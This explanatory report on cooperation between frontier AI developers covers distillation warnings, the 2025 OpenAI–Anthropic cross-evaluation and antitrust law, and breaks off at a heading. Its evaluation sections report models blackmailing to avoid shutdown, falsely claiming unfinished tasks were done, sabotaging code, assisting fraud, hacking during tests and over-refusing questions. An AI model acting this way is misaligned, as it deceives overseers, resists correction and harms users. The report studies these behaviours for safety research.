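Helen Toner's account, which she gave senators between the other two, is consistent with both. She said that companies shared some information about distillation, but she had heard privately that their lawyers advised them to limit it. The three accounts suggest that by June the companies were exchanging warnings, though cautiously, and had no common defence. Meserole's statement is the best evidence that they had no common defence, because he made it on the record and it did not make his organisation look good.

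Little has been made public since then. OpenAI's warning about the July campaign shows that members still use the channel to report distillation, but not whether they have begun to plan a joint response. In September, the security agencies urged members to compare activity across developers, clouds and resellers. The agencies also recommended that each company subtly alter its answers to suspected copiers so that the copied models perform worse. A company can do this alone, but customers it wrongly suspects would also get worse answers, without knowing why.

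### How much a copier gains

The value of this sharing depends on how much distillation helps the companies that do it, and the main sources disagree about how much it does. The security agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". Toner doubts it is the only reason, or even the main one, that Chinese developers keep up. She gives at least as much weight to other factors, including the skill of their own researchers.

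Toner's argument relies on the fact that distillation produces only training data. A Chinese developer still needs chips, engineers and a base model good enough to learn from that data.

The amounts of copied text give some support to both sides. The agencies speak of billions of tokens, while developers train frontier models on trillions of words, so the copied text is perhaps a thousandth of the total. But it probably goes into the last stages of training, when developers use much less data and choose it much more carefully. A few billion tokens of good worked solutions could greatly improve a model's coding while adding little to its general knowledge.

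Although the agencies may have intelligence that Toner lacked in April, the reasoning they published is weak. They infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but those show how much the Chinese companies wanted the data, not how much they gained from it.

Test scores don't settle the matter either. SCSP reproduces an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. On it, the best Chinese model was about 3 points behind the best American one in January 2025 and about 9 points behind in November. The gap grew in a year when, according to the agencies, the copying was well under way. It might have grown more without the copying, and SCSP cautions that such data can't separate the effect of distillation from real engineering progress. A proper test would compare two versions of the same Chinese model, one trained with the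 copied data and one without. Only the developers could run that test, and they have no reason to publish the result.

Even if distillation matters a great deal, sharing warnings may not stop it. Uren (2026) made this argument in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, a few days after Anthropic accused Alibaba. Events so far support the argument. Alibaba's campaign began on April 22, about two weeks after Bloomberg reported the joint effort, and was bigger than the three earlier campaigns combined. Anthropic did detect it, but Alibaba had already collected the answers.

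### Safety or market protection

The Forum's agreement covers risks to public safety, so members can use it to share information about distillation only if distillation poses such a risk. Meserole argues that it does, because a student model learns its teacher's abilities but not necessarily its safeguards. If the copier then publishes the weights, anyone can use those abilities, and no company can watch for misuse or close an account. He notes that attackers have already used DeepSeek's models in cyberattacks.

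This argument is strongest for hacking. In September, Anthropic warned that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*), and the security agencies list Z.AI among the companies that copied models. If distillation let Z.AI build that model even a few months sooner, Glasswing's partners had less time to repair their software.

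But the missing safeguards are a problem with any capable open-weight model, even one whose developer copied nothing. The safety argument for fighting distillation therefore holds only if copying makes such models arrive sooner or perform better. Toner and the security agencies disagree about whether it does.

One argument that the companies are protecting their market is that their own rules, in practice, depend on whether the copier competes with them. A rule written purely for safety would depend on whether the student model was dangerous, whoever trained it. The campaigns also targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, the skills that businesses pay Anthropic for. That is limited evidence of a commercial motive, because Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to the same skills.

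The companies' behaviour over open-weight models also made critics suspicious. In July, Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting such models. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but added their names days later. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, took Anthropic's explanation to mean that it wanted to ban whatever makes those models useful.

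Others doubt that the American companies are simply victims. The Decoder remarked on the irony of their complaints about data theft; the companies trained their own models partly on text collected from the internet. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, would do nothing about Chinese distillation and suggested letting American developers distill frontier models too, according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). That would help American start-ups, which Y Combinator funds, and hurt the companies whose models they copied.

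Commercial interest is enough to explain why Anthropic, Google and OpenAI cooperate against copying, because a cheap imitation of any one of their models takes customers from all three. It is a much weaker explanation for warning one another about jailbreaks, since a company could let a rival be embarrassed. The Forum's jailbreak collections are therefore better evidence of a concern for safety than its work on distillation. Its plan to share with non-members could provide more evidence. SpaceXAI would be an obvious non-member to include, because the security agencies list Grok among the models that Chinese companies have copied.

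## Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on August 27. No other pair of frontier developers is known to have done this. Such testing lets a rival choose what to look for, whereas a developer that warns its rivals about an attack decides what to tell them.

### The 2025 exchange

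The tests measured alignment, meaning how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers and users intend. Each company tested models the other had released, and ran the same tests on its own models for comparison.

| | OpenAI as tester | Anthropic as tester |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's models | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |
| Main behaviours | Obeying the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, inventing facts, scheming | Helping with misuse, flattering users, resisting shutdown, whistleblowing, sabotage |

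OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters. This let testers see how the models themselves behaved, but the results look worse than what an ordinary customer would have got.

OpenAI found the largest difference in how the models handled questions they might get wrong. With web search turned off, the Claude models refused as many as 70% of questions in some tests. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more. Which models did better depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

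OpenAI tested for scheming with 13 staged scenarios, running each 100 times. One checked whether a model working as a programmer would falsely report that it had finished an impossible task. The two companies' models schemed at nearly the same average rate. However, OpenAI and the evaluation firm Apollo Research had built almost all the scenarios by looking for failures in OpenAI's smaller models. Scenarios built to find Claude's weaknesses might have caught Claude more often.

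In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than Claude or OpenAI's o3 to help with simulated requests about making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, according to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They often helped when a tester simply asked. o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but it wrongly refused about 4% of requests in extreme cases, compared with under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model tried blackmail to avoid being shut down when given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive, in scenarios that Anthropic described as artificial.

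These scores are out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 about three weeks before the reports came out, and both companies have since replaced every model in the exchange. The methods and their weaknesses are still relevant to any future exchange.

### What a rival adds

A rival brings tests that the developer's own staff did not think of. OpenAI found most of Anthropic's tests close to its own research, but valued a few in less conventional areas, including whistleblowing and conversations about spirituality. Anthropic also used an automated agent to explore each model in 50 investigations of about 100 turns, so it could follow up on odd behaviour that a fixed list of questions would miss.

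A rival also has no reason to want the model to do well. A developer's own testers work for a company that is waiting to sell the model, and a serious finding could delay the release. In 2025, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have favored its own models. Anthropic ranked OpenAI's o3 above Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported that Claude was the best of all the models at handling conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's.

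Both companies knew they were about to publish reports on each other's models, which gave them a reason to be polite. One exchange isn't enough to tell whether they were being fair or cautious.

Some of the bias was accidental. OpenAI used an automatic grader to judge whether models had resisted jailbreaks, and it marked some of Claude's tactful refusals as failures. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's evaluation risked favouring Claude, because it relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, and most of its tests used a text format that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Both companies disclosed these problems, which are not apparent from the scores alone.

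### What a rival can't see

A rival developer testing a model through an API can see what the model does but has to guess why. It can't search the training data for the source of a fault, so it can report the fault but can't say much about how to fix it.

A developer may also test a rival's model in a setting that the rival's customers rarely use. In one of OpenAI's tests, models played a maths tutor who must not give away the answer, while a student tried to persuade them to reveal it. OpenAI's API has an extra channel for developers' instructions. Claude's has no equivalent, so OpenAI left the channel out to make the comparison fairer. When OpenAI put it back, GPT-4.1's score rose to more than 0.75 out of 1, and o3's to more than 0.98. Similarly, all the models did extremely well on the questions about real people once they could search the web.

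The most serious gap is that rivals can test only the versions on sale. Developers use new models internally before release, and sometimes use models they never release. AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, quoted in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), warned that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" for such use. If a model in internal use damages the company's systems or escapes its controls, rivals who tested only an earlier public model will have had no warning from that test.

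### Why a rival makes an awkward tester

OpenAI warned readers not to treat its results as an exact comparison of the two companies' systems. But according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, the companies believed such tests would help businesses choose the models that suit them. If a business reads that GPT-4.1 helps people plan attacks, it has a reason to buy Claude, so a tester can gain customers by finding something alarming in a rival's model. Publishing the tests limits this incentive because others can rerun them, and Anthropic promised to release its testing materials.

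The tester may also learn something about how to build a better model. During the 2025 tests, OpenAI's researchers read Claude's step-by-step reasoning and printed passages of it in their report. They noticed, for example, that Claude Opus 4 tended to avoid words connected with lying even when it was being deceptive, whereas o3 was usually explicit about its plans. Access to this reasoning helps with safety, because a company can monitor a model more easily if its intentions are written down. The reasoning also has commercial value, which is why OpenAI encrypts its own models' reasoning.

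*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), a financial columnist's account of a later attempt, calls distillation the "quiet obstacle". For tests of public models, this objection is weaker than it looks, because a company that wants to copy Claude can already collect answers from the public version, and a tester that uses a known account is easier to watch. The objection is stronger when tests involve relaxed safeguards or unreleased models, because the tester then gets answers that nobody can buy.

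### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI

Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude on August 1, 2025, between the tests and the reports. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test GPT-5. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms of service.

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from reverse-engineering its models (working out how they are built) or using them to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI can't use Claude to build the next GPT, for example, though a bank can use it to write its accounting software. The rule lets Anthropic sell to almost anyone without helping its competitors catch up.

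A developer tests other models partly to improve its own. OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools and compared the two companies' models on coding, creative writing and safety, including prompts about self-harm and defamation, and could then adjust its own models. A chatbot that responds better to someone considering self-harm is both safer and a better competing product, so the terms, read strictly, could forbid even the testing that everyone wants.

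When Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, its spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, promised that OpenAI would keep API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems" and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

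Nulty complained about engineers using Anthropic's coding tools, while Wong defended comparing models. The two spokespeople were addressing somewhat different issues, so both may have been right. But a promise to the press doesn't define where a safety test ends and product research begins. As long as Anthropic decides that itself, a rival that wants to publish something embarrassing to Anthropic can't be sure it will keep its access.

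### The agreement that was never signed

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026. Early in the year, they and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for flaws and dangers, as first reported in The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarised the proposed terms:

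- Each company would get API access to models that the other already sold.
- Unreleased models were excluded.
- Neither company would keep the other's data from the tests.

A binding contract would have given the tester a firmer right of access than a spokesperson's promise. The rule on data would have eased much of the worry about distillation, if each company trusted the other to delete what it had collected. But excluding unreleased models would have left the largest gap of 2025 open.

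The talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned them "for unknown reasons", in the words of a news summary that Ehsan quotes. Neither company has publicly explained why. By late September 2026 they had not published a second exchange, and there is no public record of an exchange involving Google, Meta or SpaceXAI.

Ehsan suggests that lawyers would have advised against it. If a company releases a model after a rival has documented a danger in it, there is written evidence that the company knew of the danger. Elon Musk has said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". The prospect of a lawsuit would help make a rival's warning effective, but it also gives a company a reason not to invite the warning. Ehsan concludes that such tests "almost certainly cannot stay voluntary". That may be too strong, since the 2025 exchange was voluntary and both companies published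 results that embarrassed them. They did so only once, however, and a company might accept that risk for a pilot but not for routine tests. Competition law could be another obstacle to regular testing.

### Testing before release

In July 2026 Musk proposed that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and review one another's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). At a conference in September he named xAI (now SpaceXAI), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers as possible participants. He argued that they could start quickly, without waiting for a new regulator, and should stop being the sole judges of their own models, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called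 cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

Testing before release would be far more useful, because the developer could still fix the model or hold it back. It would also be riskier for the developer, because the rival would learn what the new model could do and roughly when it would go on sale, and could rush to release its own. The rival would also have a motive to raise a false alarm, since a delay would help it catch up.

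Including Chinese developers makes the plan much harder to carry out. Anthropic could be giving an early look at its next model to companies it has accused of copying Claude.

Developers can test a competitor's public models without an agreement by buying access like any other customer. Participants in an Anthropic research fellowship and researchers at the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab wrote over 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between two principles. They found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in staged scenarios. Such studies cover more companies than the 2025 exchange did, but the companies tested don't have to relax any safeguards or respond to the findings.

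A developer can also share its tests and let its rivals run them privately. Anthropic has published Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to build test environments for other models, according to the company's *Alignment Science Blog*. OpenAI or Google could use it on an unreleased model without showing the model to anyone. They would get a competitor's ideas about what to test, but they would again be evaluating their own models and could keep a bad result secret.

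### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators include CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups such as Apollo Research. They have no models to sell, so they have little reason to copy a developer's methods or exaggerate its faults. For that reason, they can sometimes get deeper access than the companies gave each other, including access to unreleased models.

In 2026 the British institute tested OpenAI and Anthropic models with internet access and with their cybersecurity filters turned off. It found more cases of models hacking during tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The researchers were not sure when the model had realized it was acting in the real world. A neutral tester avoids the commercial conflict, but it can still make mistakes when setting up a dangerous test.

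Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators by the autumn of 2026. However, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about the evaluators' independence and the maturity of their methods. Evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with a developer because they need its consent to test an unreleased model or turn off a model's filters. A rival developer has its own income and its own models to work on, so it depends less on that goodwill. But it needs the same consent, and the developer has much better reasons to refuse.

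## What competition law allows

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, limits what rival companies may agree to do. The main US statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It has no exception for cooperation on safety, so AI developers have to work out which joint plans a court would accept.

### Two ways of judging an agreement

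Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal in themselves, or "per se", mainly agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. If two bakeries agree to bake less bread, a court will not ask whether bread became more expensive or whether the bakers had a good reason, because such agreements are so likely to harm customers.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Two bakeries that jointly tested an oven for fire risk would probably pass. But the inquiry requires a lot of evidence about the market, and a company can spend years in court even if its agreement was legal.

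Both tests apply only where there is an agreement. A developer that delays a model on its own has not conspired with anyone. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that courts have also declined to find a conspiracy where competitors merely watch one another and act alike.

A company can face an antitrust suit even if the federal government doesn't object to its conduct. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, but state attorneys general, businesses and individuals can also sue. Businesses and individuals bring most antitrust cases and can recover three times what they lost.

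### Four kinds of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

The order below is a judgement based on cases from other industries, and the details of a particular agreement could change it.

| Cooperation | Likely test | Legal risk | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Rule of reason | Low | Adding prices, costs or launch plans |
| Joint testing | Rule of reason | Low for public models, higher for unreleased ones | Learning what a rival will launch, and when |
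| Agreeing to limit a release | Possibly per se | High | Agreeing which customers to refuse |
| Agreeing to slow development | Probably per se | Highest | Firm commitments, monitoring and penalties |

Sharing threat data is the safest form of cooperation under competition law because companies can exchange a list of an attacker's network addresses without revealing what either will charge or sell. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said jointly that antitrust should not be a roadblock to sharing information about cyber threats. Even so, members of the Frontier Model Forum have been cautious about discussing distillation.

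Joint testing is riskier with unreleased models, since the tester learns about a competitor's next product. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives this risk as one possible reason why Anthropic and OpenAI tested only public models in 2025. This is a guess, and fear of copying would explain the choice equally well.

A limited release is a problem only if competitors agree on it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own, and a company is normally free to decide whom it supplies. But Just Security describes a case where several American companies have similar new models. If one company restricts its model and another does not, Chinese developers can distil the unrestricted one. To prevent this, the companies would have to restrict their models together, and a court could see that as an agreement to restrict output.

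An agreement to slow development goes further, because it can stop products from existing at all. In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause work on it and other developers should pause work on similar models. Felstead assessed four versions of the scheme:

- If each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, the legal risk is low.
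- If the developers sign a contract to pause, a court could well condemn it per se.
- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

The second version would most reliably make competitors keep their promises. But Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a plaintiff would use the same commitments, checks and penalties to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

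In an older promise of this kind, OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead thinks keeping the promise could break the Sherman Act, because the other project would presumably have to agree to the help. The charter is so vague about when the promise applies that the question may never come up.

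### Why safety is a weak defence

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

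A company can defend an agreement under the rule of reason by showing that it helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. It can't argue that the public would be better off with less competition, because Congress decided when it passed the Sherman Act that competition generally produces better results.

The case for a joint delay is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument. Developers would have to say that racing each other pushes them to release models before testing them properly, which amounts to saying that competition lowers quality and endangers the public.

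Felstead suggests that a court might still be more lenient with AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with the developers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so AI differs mainly in the scale of the harm.

Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with an arrangement, or when an industry can't offer its product without some agreement between competitors. Football teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. Developers could make the first argument, since an agreement to pause AI research would be new to judges. The second helps them less, because each developer can sell a model without its rivals' consent.

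### Existing ways to get reassurance

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which explained how they would assess joint projects and described "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal.

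The agencies have since asked for public comments on new guidelines. The research institute RAND and several other organisations urged the agencies to address AI. New guidelines could reassure companies' lawyers, but they would describe only how two federal agencies intend to act, so a state or a customer could still sue.

A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which sets out how the department views the plan under antitrust law. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. According to Just Security, both often take months. That is too slow for a warning about a jailbreak that attackers are already using, but it may be acceptable for a standards body or a regular programme of tests.

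The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers firmer protection for joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason, and a plaintiff who wins may recover only the actual loss, not three times that amount. Felstead believes well-designed safety projects could qualify because the act covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information. The act also applies the rule of reason to standards organisations, which could help the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

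The act suits formal projects better than a quick call between two researchers, because companies have to notify the government of a venture to get the act's full benefits. It also expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it doesn't cover an agreement between developers to delay a release.

The closest precedent for an AI exemption is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies were still nervous after the agencies' reassuring statement of April 2014, so Congress wrote an exemption into law 20 months later. The act lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats, and help one another against them, for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law. Just Security concedes that this may not have changed much about what was legal. Its main effect was to make companies more certain of what the law allowed.

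Some warnings between AI developers may already qualify for the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress had in mind threats such as an attack on a developer's network, so the exemption probably does not cover a finding that a new model can help someone design a biological virus.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill based on the 2015 act. The press release from Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would also let competitors agree to delay AI development, which the press release does not mention.

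#### The six risks

Companies would get protection only for work on one of six risks:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a company that one of them controls, steals, distils, weaponises, develops or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes its operators to lose control of it, with serious effects on security, health or safety.
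4. AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, restrict or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above.
6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of those dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

Besides theft, the first risk includes AI that a Chinese company develops entirely by itself, if that AI seriously threatens national security. American developers could therefore try to use the exemption to act jointly against a foreign competitor that had copied nothing.

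Fraud, job losses and harm to a chatbot's users are not on the list, so if OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to compare how their models respond to people considering suicide, they would still have to rely on the ordinary rules of competition law.

#### Exchanging information and help

Companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk if they did so in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with it. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another chips for a safety test. The recipient would have to use the information or assistance for security and have reasonable internal controls, which might mean keeping a rival's test results away from its sales and product teams.

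Under the bill, a purpose is exclusive if no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serves other ends. Companies that share information about distillation could find this hard to prove. If Google and Anthropic exchange details of a reseller that copies their models, they protect both national security and their own sales. A reseller that lost its accounts with both companies could argue that the commercial purpose was substantial.

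#### Agreeing to a delay

Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, again only to reduce a covered risk. Before starting, they would have to send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, stating the risk and the scope of the restriction.

The developers would not need the department's approval or have to wait for an answer, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The department would have to keep the notice from the public and could use it only in connection with an injunction, a court order to stop an activity. Customers might therefore wait months for a model without knowing that its developer had agreed with a competitor to withhold it.

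#### Proof, excluded conduct and injunctions

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company accused of breaking antitrust law would have to prove that it qualified, by showing that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill requires. The bill would make a company less likely to lose a lawsuit, but the company might still have to defend against one.

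The bill does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. According to the press release, these limits apply to the whole bill, but in the text they apply only to exchanges of information and help. This difference matters little for price fixing, since a right to delay AI doesn't include a right to agree on its price. It could matter for boycotts, because two developers might describe a joint refusal to serve certain customers as a limit on the "use" of AI.

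The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that violated antitrust law. The exemption would not prevent such an order if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if the government showed that their plan was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, for instance by giving a less careful developer the lead.

Bob Latta, a Republican congressman, had proposed an earlier version in June that gave the government more power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would also require companies to notify the FTC before a joint delay. They would lose their immunity if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". This would reassure a company's lawyers less than the Senate bill, because the agencies could remove the immunity on their own judgement.

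### Two firms hold back a model for 60 days

Suppose two developers each discover, a week before launch, that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. They agree to delay both launches for 60 days while they build and test filters.

Under present law, a court could condemn the agreement per se without considering the virus. If customers then proved that the delay had made them pay $50 million more for older models, the damages would be triple that amount, or $150 million. The developers could avoid this risk by each deciding independently to wait, but then neither could be sure that the other would.

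The government's voluntary review does not solve the problem either. Each developer could separately give officials 30 days with its model, but if the two agreed to give them 60 days, they would again be coordinating a delay.

Under the Schiff–Banks bill, they could proceed as follows:

1. They confirm that the danger is on the list. Help with a biological weapon is.
2. Before the delay begins, they send the Justice Department a notice that names the risk, the two models and the 60 days.
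3. They hold back the models and exchange test results, which they keep away from their sales staff.
4. If a customer sues, they use the test results to prove why they waited. A message from a manager celebrating two more months of sales for the old model would hurt their case.
5. If the Justice Department thinks the delay is making matters worse, it can go to court to end it.

If the filters were not ready on day 60, the developers could extend the delay, presumably after a new notice. Several short extensions could add up to a long pause that no official had approved. The bill would also make the agreement lawful without giving either developer a way to check that the other had kept it.

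### The defence bill

Supporters tried to pass the exemption as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. Congress passes a version of this act every year, so lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to it. The House Armed Services Committee approved its draft on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Latta's amendment followed two weeks later.

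On September 15, a person familiar with the matter said that the Schiff–Banks bill was now part of the annual defence bill, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026). Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. The past tense, and "sought" in the headline, suggest that the exemption's place in the bill was no longer certain.

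*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. The chambers released new texts on December 8 but still had differences to settle (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has divisions on forests and water projects, so an antitrust clause would not be unusual.

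It is unclear whether the exemption survived the negotiations. It was not law on December 8, so developers still had to follow the ordinary rules.

### Whether developers need an exemption

Supporters of the bill argue that uncertainty about the law does harm even where cooperation is legal. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that cautious in-house lawyers would block most contact between ordinary employees of competing developers unless the government offered guidance or a safe harbour. Employees of leading developers often say the same off the record, according to Just Security. Small companies may find cooperation even harder because they have fewer people to spare for legal reviews.

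This evidence comes largely from the companies and from people who want the law changed. The Just Security article is by people who helped develop the proposal and advised the sponsors. Blaming antitrust law is also convenient for a company that would rather not help its competitors. In the sponsors' press release, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI supports the bill partly because companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

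Google also endorsed the bill, but OpenAI has been less enthusiastic. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety, and compared this to cooperation between airlines. Yet Just Security lists OpenAI among the developers that had for years asked the government to act on antitrust concerns.

OpenAI may have changed its position, or it may have been talking about different kinds of cooperation. Lehane's view is reasonable for sharing warnings and writing standards, and the companies have already exchanged warnings and test results without an exemption. That view is much harder to defend for a joint delay, which carries the greatest legal risk.

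Other requests went further than the Schiff–Banks bill. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from its competitors.

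It is reasonable to suspect that a joint slowdown would protect the leading developers from competition, because they could keep selling their existing models while spending less on training new ones. However, developers that had not joined could use the time to catch up. The suspicion would be stronger if a slowdown also bound smaller companies against their will, but the Schiff–Banks bill would not force anyone to take part.

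In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an informal survey by the business lobby group the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, most of the unnamed antitrust experts opposed a special statute to create an exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, saying the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives.

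Guidance would probably be enough for sharing threat data, where the main obstacle is lawyers' caution. Guidance would not be enough for a joint delay, because a customer could sue even if both federal agencies approved. To delay jointly, developers need either an exemption or a law that requires them to stop. Felstead prefers a legal requirement as the cleanest solution but considers it the least likely in the near term.

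### State law and Europe

State legislatures, as well as Congress, may be able to help. Another proposal in Just Security is titled *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*. The most obvious legal basis for that claim is the state-action doctrine, which the Supreme Court established in *Parker v. Brown* in 1943. Under this doctrine and later rulings, private companies can be exempt from federal antitrust law if a state clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises their conduct.

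California, where several of the developers have their headquarters, could in principle pass such a law. State officials would then have to review any joint delay, and receiving a form from a company would probably not be enough. Their review would protect the public more than a secret notice to the Justice Department would, but they would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether a model was still dangerous.

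A US state or federal exemption would not bind the European Union. EU competition law is fairly favorable to joint research. According to a 2023 EU regulation that Felstead quotes, such cooperation is expected to promote progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. Joint safety tests could fit that description, but a joint pause fits it badly because the regulation's expected benefits for consumers include new products and quicker launches.

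## Plans for common standards and a joint slowdown

By the summer of 2026, frontier developers were warning one another about attacks, and two had tested each other's models, but none had publicly promised a competitor that it would hold anything back. Between July and September, leaders of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI each publicly supported common standards, slower development, or both.

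### Hassabis's proposal

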